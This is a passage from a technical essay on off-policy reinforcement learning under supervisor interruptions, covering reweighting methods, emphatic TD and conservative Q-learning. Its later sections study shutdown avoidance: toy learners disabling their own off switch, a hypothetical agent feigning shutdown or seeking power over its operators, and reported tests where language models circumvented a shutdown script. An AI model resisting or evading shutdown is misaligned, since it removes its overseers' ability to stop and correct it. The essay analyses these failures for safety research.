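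*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) avoids the product by weighting each state directly. It weights a transition by $w(s)\,\rho(s,a)$, where $w(s) = d^\pi(s)/d(s)$ is the state's share of visits under the policy being learned, divided by its share of the data. In the example with the waits, $w$ is 1 in every room if all visits count equally, and every run is useful.

The designer doesn't know $d^\pi$, but visits have to add up: the agent can only be in a state if it started there or moved there. In the corridor, 100 weighted moves leave room 2 for room 3 while the log has only ten arrivals, so each arrival needs a weight of 10. With discounted visits and a share $d_0$ of runs starting in each state, the condition is

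$$w(s')\,d(s') = (1-\gamma)\,d_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} w(s)\,\rho(s,a)\,d(s,a)\,p(s' \mid s,a)$$

In a large task, the log may contain each state only once, which is too little data to check the condition for each state separately. Liu and colleagues instead multiply both sides by a test function, sum over all states, and look for the weights that minimize the largest mismatch across many test functions. On a simulated taxi task with 2,000 states, they estimated a policy's average reward almost as accurately as they could from that policy's own runs. Longer runs improved their estimates but worsened those based on products. They did not learn a value for each state, which they left to future work.

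This method needs to know $b$. Orseau and Armstrong's agent could supply it, because $\theta$ and $I(s)$ are part of its own program. If a human decides case by case when to step in, nobody may know the probabilities. Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, estimate the ratio for state-action pairs from the transitions alone. They start from the fact that $\tfrac12 m x^2 - n x$ is lowest at $x = n/m$. If $m$ is a pair's share of the data and $n$ its share under the policy being learned, the best $x$ is the ratio they want. Averaging $x$ over the policy's own visits would require data from that policy, so they substitute

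$$x(s,a) = \nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nu(s',a')\right]$$

for a new function $\nu$, with $a'$ drawn from the policy being learned. Along a run, the discounted terms cancel one after another until only $\nu$ at the start remains. The problem becomes

$$\min_\nu\ \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[x(s,a)^2\right] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\left[\nu(s_0,a_0)\right]$$

which needs only logged transitions, starting states and the policy itself. In Nachum and colleagues' tests, this gave more accurate estimates of policies' rewards than earlier ratio methods.

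### Emphatic learning

Sutton, Mahmood and White take a different route. Their principle is that a learner that updates one state should also update the states it bootstraps from, in proportion. Their method, emphatic TD learning, keeps a running number called the follow-on trace, which starts at $F_0 = 1$ and changes at each step to

$$F_t = \gamma\,\rho_{t-1}\,F_{t-1} + 1$$

The learner multiplies each TD update by $F_t\,\rho_t$. $F_t$ is the sum of 1, which counts the current visit, and a term that measures how strongly the estimates made earlier in the run depend on the current one.

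The two-state learner lacked this when interruptions made it diverge. The table gives the expected change in $w$ per episode, divided by $\alpha w$, for the different weights. Negative numbers mean that $w$ shrinks towards its correct value of 0.

| θ | No weights | Action ratio | Action and state ratios | Emphatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.8 | −6.8 | −6.8 | −42.8 |
| 0.5 | +0.11 | −0.58 | −6.8 | −10.1 |
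| 0.9 | +0.72 | −0.04 | −6.8 | −7.2 |
| 0.99 | +0.79 | +0.03 | −6.8 | −6.8 |

Here the action ratio raises the threshold for divergence from about 0.46 to about 0.94, but a schedule that takes $\theta$ to 1 still crosses it. Emphatic learning is stable at every $\theta$ below 1. Sutton, Mahmood and White prove this for any linear model with non-redundant features and a fixed target policy, provided the behaviour policy sometimes takes each action the target policy would take.

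Emphatic learning weights states as if the agent switched to the base policy from wherever the interrupted agent was, so it doesn't recreate the uninterrupted mix of states. Suppose each errand in the two-yards example starts in the corridor to one of the yards, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The trace is then $0.9 \times 2 + 1 = 2.8$ in yard A and $0.9 + 1 = 1.9$ in yard B. The estimate for carrying is $98/155$, or 0.63, which is between 0.54 with interruptions and 0.70 without them, and happens to be high enough for the robot to carry.

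The method's weakness is its variance. In one of Sutton, Mahmood and White's examples, the behaviour policy takes the right action half the time. If only the first state counts, the trace after $t$ steps is $1.8^t$ with probability $0.5^t$ and 0 otherwise. Its mean, $0.9^t$, shrinks towards 0, but its variance, $1.62^t - 0.81^t$, grows without limit. After 20 steps, about one run in a million has a trace of 127,000 and the rest have a trace of 0. In their 50 simulated runs of the same two-state problem with all states counted, ordinary off-policy TD diverged every time. Most emphatic learners approached the correct value, though a few jumped far from it before coming back.

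For an agent that a supervisor can interrupt at every step, the average squared trace grows by a factor of $\gamma^2/(1-\theta)$ per step. The variance therefore grows without bound once $\theta$ exceeds $1-\gamma^2$, which is 0.19 for a discount of 0.9 and 0.02 for 0.99. *On Convergence of Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) proves that learning still converges, and the 2025 stability theorem by Liu, Chen and Zhang also allows noise of unlimited variance. In practice, large variance may require very small learning rates. In *Truncated Emphatic Temporal Difference Methods for Prediction and Control*, Zhang and Whiteson (2021) compute the trace from a limited number of past steps, which reduces its variance and lets them analyse learning from finite data.

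### What no weight can restore

All of these methods assume overlap, meaning that the data include every state-action pair the policy being learned would visit. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) still lists this as a formal assumption. Where a pair is missing from the data, computing the ratio would mean dividing by zero. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) sets the ratio to zero there by convention, so the learner leaves those pairs out instead of guessing.

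Overlap can hold and still be too small to be useful. If an interruption can end the run with probability $\theta$ at each of $L$ steps, the states beyond those steps need a weight equal to the coverage ratio, $(1-\theta)^{-L}$, which is 1,024 at $\theta = 0.5$ and $L = 10$. Weighting states instead of runs doesn't reduce this, because no route to those states has a lower risk of interruption. If the reward at the far end is 0 or 2 with equal chance, a learner that has seen only one reward there will estimate the value as 0 or 2 rather than the average of 1, whatever the weight.

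Limiting the weights makes learning steadier but brings back some of the original bias. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, suggest raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.5 would reduce a weight of 1,024 to 32, so the far end would get about a thirtieth of the emphasis it should have.

Reweighting also has little effect on a network that can fit all its targets exactly, and it can't add the alternative actions that were missing from the passive agents' data in the tandem experiments.

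### How well does reweighting work in practice?

In *AVG-DICE*, Che, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared ratio estimators on classic control tasks and simulated robots. The aim was to estimate a policy's average reward from data collected by behaviour policies that were noisier versions of it. Most of the existing estimators did worse than plain off-policy TD, which leaves the state shares uncorrected. Their method fits a model to the discounted product of ratios at each visit, so it averages over different routes to similar states. It was the most accurate on most tasks and sometimes reduced the error by orders of magnitude. But when they changed the discount on the Walker robot without retuning, it did worse than plain TD.

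Van der Laan and Kallus tested almost exactly the repair that an interrupted learner needs, keeping the targets and changing only the weights in the fit. With exact weights, learning was stable on a version of Baird's counterexample, where the unweighted method converged slowly or diverged. They then estimated the weights from data on a cart-pole task, using 50 datasets of 25,000 transitions each. The weighted method was better on 44 of the 50 datasets, but it reduced the average error in the policy's value by only 14%, from 6.00 to 5.15. The shift in this test was also mild. Weighting typically left an effective sample size of about 76% of the number of transitions, and long chains of interruptions would leave far less.

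Both experiments evaluated a fixed policy, but Q-learning changes its policy as it learns, so the correct weights change too. In *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025), van der Laan and Kallus replace the maximum in the target with a smoother version and recompute the weights as they gradually sharpen it toward the maximum. They prove that the method converges from any starting point if the model can represent the true values and other conditions, including overlap, hold. Their proof requires a convex set of candidate functions, which standard neural networks don't provide.

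For learners that use a replay buffer, *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) identifies a drawback of changing the sampling weights. Uniform sampling makes the best statistical use of the stored data, although sampling that favours the states the policy needs can get close to its own limit in fewer updates. A similar problem occurs in reinforcement learning for language models. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a correction with both a state ratio and an action ratio, and notes that practical methods often focus on the action ratio, even though the mismatch in states accumulates over long outputs.

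### Collecting the missing data

New data can undo effects of interruptions that reweighting can't. But the supervisor usually had a reason to interrupt, and each way of getting the data gives up some of the protection the interruptions provided.

Orseau and Armstrong have the agent ignore some interruptions at random by keeping $\theta$ below 1. In the warehouse an ignored interruption occasionally leaves the robot wet, but at the edge of a cliff it could destroy the robot. The number of ignored stops depends on how the software makes the random choice. Suppose a supervisor calls for a stop at each of ten steps, and the designer wants one run in ten to get past all of them. If the software draws separately at each step, as in Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, it has to ignore each stop with a probability of about 79%, which comes to about 350 ignored stops per 100 runs. If it draws once per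 run, it can obey every stop in 90 runs and ignore all ten in each of the other 10, which comes to 100 ignored stops, but the robot then has no working stop during those 10 runs. A designer could also have the agent ignore only the stops that are harmless to ignore, but the agent would then still have no data from the dangerous places.

Some training runs can start beyond the point of interruption. In the corridor at $\theta = 0.9$, adding 90 runs that start in room 3 to every 100 ordinary runs would give each room 100 visits, but moves to the right from room 2 would still be rare. Someone would also have to put a physical robot in the place the supervisor wanted to keep it out of, and the robot would then run a half-trained policy there. The starting states should also resemble those the robot would reach by itself, because a drone that starts at rest, for example, learns little about arriving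 at full speed.

**Simulating the rest of the run.** A simulator can continue from the point of interruption without endangering anyone. Liu and colleagues point out that this requires a reliable model, which many real tasks don't have. A model learned from the interrupted data will be least accurate where the interruptions left gaps, as happened to the tandem agent that learned a model of its maze. Simulation then only postpones the danger, because the simulated values may get their first real test in the situations that made people intervene.

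**Training first without interruptions** trivially meets Orseau and Armstrong's definition, but the agent then has no supervisor when it makes the most mistakes. Che and colleagues mention surgical robots and self-driving vehicles as cases where running an unqualified policy could kill people. Training in a fenced-off area lowers the risk, provided that what the agent learns there also holds outside.

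If the agent keeps learning after this first stage, interrupted data gradually replace the earlier data in its replay buffer. To counter this, the designer could reserve half of every batch for the uninterrupted transitions. In the corridor at $\theta = 0.9$, this would raise the shares of rooms 3 and 4 from 4.5% to about 15% each. This works only while the old data still describe the environment. But environments change, which is why Orseau and Armstrong want agents that people can interrupt during learning.

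## Does missing data teach a learner to avoid interruptions?

Interruptions do not change the values that a tabular Q-learner ends up with, and the learner gains nothing by preventing them. These are separate claims, and the first fails when the values share parameters. In the two yards, stopping half of the trips to yard A changed the robot's choice of task. This doesn't mean the robot will learn to avoid interruptions, because wrong values can lead it to choose any action, including one that takes it straight to the supervisor.

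### Errors in either direction

Suppose a robot at a fork can either sort boxes, which gives a reward of 0.6 and ends the episode, or go to a gate, which gives no reward. Continuing through the gate gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, but a supervisor may force the robot to stop at the gate, which gives no reward and also ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, going to the gate is worth 0.9 without interruptions, compared with 0.6 for sorting boxes, so the robot should go to the gate.

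If the supervisor has stopped the robot at the gate every time so far, the log contains no example of continuing, so a neural network's estimate of its value, $g$, is a guess. The Q-learning target for going to the gate is $0.9 \max(g, 0)$, and the robot goes if $g$ is above 0.67. If $g$ is 0.5, the robot stays at the fork and looks as if it is avoiding its supervisor. If $g$ is 1.5, it goes to the gate, which is the right choice here. But if continuing were really worth only 0.5, the same estimate would send the robot to the gate on errand after errand, the supervisor would stop it there, and it would look as if it were seeking interruptions.

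The direction of the error depends on the network's initial weights and on which familiar states it treats as similar to the gate. In the two yards, the estimate for carrying also fell or rose depending on which yard's trips the supervisor stopped. Taking the maximum over several uncertain estimates favours overestimates, but that draws the agent towards unfamiliar actions rather than away from them.

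### How an interruption blocks the usual correction

A learner that collects its own data normally corrects its overestimates by acting on them. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this corrective feedback.

Bootstrapping makes the correction less reliable, even without interruptions. Kumar and colleagues describe a small tree of seven states in which every run starts at the root and only the leaves give reward. The agent visits each leaf less often than the root, so errors at the leaves last longest, and the agent uses these wrong values to update the states above. More visits to the root don't help, because its error comes from the states below. They also trained a neural network on every transition in a small task and found long periods in which the error grew most in the states that the policy visited most.

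They also prove that the number of full refits needed can grow like $\gamma^{-H}$ in a tree of depth $H$, even when the features represent the optimal values almost perfectly. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this factor is only about 3 for a depth of 10, but about 190 for a depth of 50. To address this, they estimate how wrong each target is and give more weight to transitions with better targets. On several simulated manipulation tasks, this method's final success rate was 50% higher than Soft Actor-Critic's. But the method can only reweight transitions that are in the log.

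An interruption removes the transition that would correct the learner's estimate of the value of continuing. The robot overestimates this value, walks to the gate, and has to stop. This adds another accurate entry for stopping to the log but leaves the estimate for continuing unchanged.

The delay is easy to calculate if each estimate changes only with its own data. Suppose continuing gives a reward of 0.5, its estimated value starts at 1.5, and the learning rate is 0.1. The estimate drops below 0.67 after 18 uninterrupted attempts. If the robot takes a random action 10% of the time, this takes about 20 errands without a supervisor and about 200 at $\theta = 0.9$. If the supervisor stops the robot every time, the estimate never changes.

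Underestimates last longer because, as Ostrovski and colleagues note, correcting them takes exploration. Suppose that continuing pays 1 and the estimate starts at 0.5. Four uninterrupted attempts are enough to raise it above 0.67. But the robot prefers to sort, so it goes to the gate on only one errand in 20, and at $\theta = 0.9$ the supervisor stops it on nine in ten of those visits. Getting four uninterrupted attempts therefore takes about 840 errands.

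So even if errors are equally common in both directions at first, the ones that keep the agent away from the gate tend to last longer than the ones that draw it in. Partway through training, a group of such agents would on average avoid the gate more than they should. This bias comes from ordinary trial and error and would also appear around a door that usually jams, but interruptions make it last longer.

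### Learners that are cautious by design

Some methods treat the estimated values of actions that are rare in the data as unreliable. Designers use them mainly for learning from a fixed log, where the agent can't test its guesses. On interrupted data, this caution can bias the errors in one direction.

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning as a remedy for extrapolation error. In its tabular form, the maximum in the target covers only actions that the batch $\mathcal{B}$ contains for the next state:

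$$r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{B}} Q(s',a')$$

In a deterministic environment, restricting the maximum to recorded actions finds the best policy that uses only state-action pairs in the data, provided that every non-terminal state a run reaches has a recorded action. If the supervisor has always stopped the robot at the gate, the maximum there includes only "stop". The value of going to the gate is then $0.9 \times 0 = 0$, whatever the network would have estimated for other actions there, so the robot sorts. Sarsa would learn the same value from the same log.

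A single uninterrupted passage is enough to correct the table. The version for neural networks is less forgiving. It trains a second model to imitate the actions in the data, draws a number of proposals from that model, adjusts them slightly, and takes the best one. Suppose it draws ten proposals at exactly the rates in the log and doesn't adjust them. The chance that all ten are "stop" is $\theta^{10}$, so the average target for going is

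$$0.9\,\bigl(1-\theta^{10}\bigr)$$

At $\theta = 0.9$ this is 0.59, just below the 0.6 for sorting. The target again depends on the interruption probability, although the method still takes a maximum over next actions.

Conservative Q-learning reaches a similar result with a penalty. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the usual squared error that lowers the values of actions the current policy favours and raises the values of actions common in the data. With $y$ for the target, $\mu$ for the favoured actions, $b$ for the behaviour policy and $\kappa$ for the weight of the penalty, the learner minimises

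$$\kappa\,\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim b}[Q(s,a)]\Bigr) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\bigl[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\bigr]$$

averaged over the states in the data. In a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y - \kappa\left(\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

The method is meant to keep the policy's estimated value no higher than its true value, and it does so if $\kappa$ is large enough to cover the sampling error. Kumar and colleagues report final returns two to five times those of earlier offline methods on many tasks.

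At the gate, the robot's base policy always continues, so $\mu$ is 1 for continuing and $b$ is $1-\theta$. The estimate is

$$1 - \kappa\,\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

The penalty is proportional to the odds of an interruption. The table gives the value of going to the gate for $\kappa = 0.05$, with the penalty applied only at the gate and enough data to remove sampling error.

| θ | Q-learning | Sarsa | Ten proposals from the data | Conservative penalty |
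|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

This version of the example adds a switch at the fork that disables the interruptions and takes one step to press. The robot can see whether the interruptions are disabled, and its log contains errands under both conditions. Once they are disabled, continuing is the usual action at the gate, so all four learners value pressing the switch at $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. A correct Q-learner doesn't press it, because going directly is worth 0.9. But the learner with ten proposals presses it once $\theta$ exceeds about 0.79, and the learner with the penalty does so above 0.67.

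These two learners disable their own off switch, although neither objective penalizes interruptions. They assign the gate a low value because interruptions make continuing rare there. A plain neural network might do better. If it represents the gate similarly whether or not the switch is off, it will carry over the value of 1 and ignore the switch.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a more general result about pessimistic methods: the policies they learn have only a small chance of leaving the states and actions in the data. These methods take later steps into account, which matters when safety interventions cut some runs short, because a familiar action can then lead to a state where the data end. An agent that copies familiar actions may reach such a state, whereas a pessimistic one tends to turn away earlier. In the proof, the method does nearly as well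 for every reward function that agrees with the data, including one with a large penalty for leaving them, so the learner behaves as if that penalty existed even though the designer never wrote one.

The effect may not be permanent. Kumar and colleagues show that the weight $\kappa$ needed for their guarantee shrinks as data accumulate, and at a fixed $\theta$ the avoidance shrinks with it. A rising $\theta$ can offset this decline. Under Orseau and Armstrong's schedule $\theta = 1 - c'/\sqrt{n}$, the odds of an interruption grow like $\sqrt{n}$, so the penalty vanishes only if $\kappa$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

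Excessive pessimism is a known fault of these methods, and researchers are still working on it. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduces it by using targets that span several steps of a recorded run, which moves the estimates closer to the behaviour policy's values. This is sensible on ordinary data, but on interrupted data those values include the effect of the interruptions, so moving towards them would bring the learner closer to Sarsa's answer.

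A designer may also want an agent to stay out of unfamiliar places. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe an idealised agent that considers a very large loss possible, although its real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new. It hands control to a trusted mentor at random intervals, and also whenever its predicted value falls too low. They prove that, if the possible loss is large enough, the agent's own policy never triggers an event that a simple rule can describe before a mentor has triggered it. They acknowledge that this also prevents the agent from taking some harmless actions. At the gate, such an agent would wait for a mentor to take it through.

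### What the guarantee promised

Orseau and Armstrong write that interruptions may bias the agent's decisions during learning, and they require only that the bias vanish with time. A network that misjudges a gate after 840 errands doesn't contradict their theorem, because the theorem doesn't cover networks or any fixed number of errands.

Defenders of off-policy learners can also distinguish avoidance caused by an error from avoidance caused by an incentive. A Sarsa learner avoids the gate because interruptions lower its expected reward, and better estimates make it avoid the gate more reliably. A Q-learner that avoids the gate does so because its value estimates are wrong, and the error would disappear with enough experience of continuing and a model able to represent the correct values. Langlois and Everitt's incentive analysis supports this distinction, since interruptions do not lower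 the values that Q-learning is designed to learn.

An overseer sees what the robot does, not why. If the robot presses the switch and disables it, the effect is the same whether the cause was a conservative penalty or learning that interruptions reduce reward. The formal definition of safe interruptibility also depends only on lost reward, so a learner with a lasting error that reduces reward fails it whatever the cause.

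The remedy still depends on the cause. If the cause is missing data, the designer can let the robot through the gate more often and see whether it stops pressing the switch. This would not fix Sarsa as long as the interruptions continue. A real incentive can also lead to more elaborate evasion than missing data probably would. Langlois and Everitt describe work by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent found inputs that fooled a learned filter on its actions. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the training method gave a negative reward for each action the overseer flagged.

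A more capable agent may still have an incentive to avoid interruptions after they are removed from its objective. Ebtekar and Cohen imagine an agent that plans as if the shutdown signal will never come, so it makes no effort to protect itself from the shutdown button. If it learns that its operators expect the button to work and would otherwise scrap the agent, it may pretend to shut down when they press it. Pretending reduces its reward, so it may try to persuade its operators or gain power over them. The argument applies only to an agent that can model its operators, which the learners in these examples can't do.

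A similar dispute over behaviour and its cause has arisen about language models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%.

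Thorstad doubts that this shows a general resistance to shutdown. The models had orders to finish a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. When researchers at Google DeepMind explained how to comply, or why the operators wanted the shutdown, resistance disappeared in the three models they tested. The tests didn't examine the gaps that interruptions leave in training data, but they do show that the same behaviour can have causes that need different remedies, and that changing the conditions can help to tell those causes apart.

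### Policy search and current language-model agents

Q-learning's guarantee is little help in predicting how these models would respond to interruptions during training. Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of sampled outputs that earned high reward. Some of these methods learn a value function to make the updates less noisy, while others only compare the rewards of several attempts at the same task. Developers publish few details about how they train their largest models, but an agent trained with policy gradients does not choose actions by picking the one with the highest learned Q-value.

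Leike and colleagues grouped policy gradient with Sarsa as methods that are not safely interruptible but can sometimes be made so with a simple change. Orseau and Armstrong proved that such a change works for Sarsa, but they left the question open for policy search.

The warehouse shows why policy gradient needs a different repair. With the interruptions, a trip outside returns 0.45 on average, against 0.6 for sorting. If the robot goes out with probability $p$, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of going, the average policy gradient is

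$$p\,(1-p)\,(0.45 - 0.6)$$

This is negative, so training makes trips outside less likely. Without interruptions, the last factor would be $0.9 - 0.6$, and training would make trips outside more likely. Leaving the forced stop out of the update doesn't prevent this effect, because the lost reward still counts against the earlier decision to go out. So this learner avoids interruptions even with perfect coverage and no approximation error.

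A designer could replace the return after an interruption with an estimate of the return the robot would have received if it had carried on. That would restore an off-policy target, but the estimate would have to come from a value function or a model, and the interrupted data contain the least information about what would have happened after those interruptions.

Current guidance for deployed agents is to build shutdown and override mechanisms into the surrounding system, outside the agent's reasoning and protected from its tampering, so that a stop works whatever values the agent has learned. Orseau and Armstrong's interruption operator also overrides the agent's choice, but El Mhamdi and colleagues note that it can make any policy interruptible and still change the policy the agent learns. A protected stop button rules out pressing the switch at the fork, but a robot can still learn to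 stay away from the gate.
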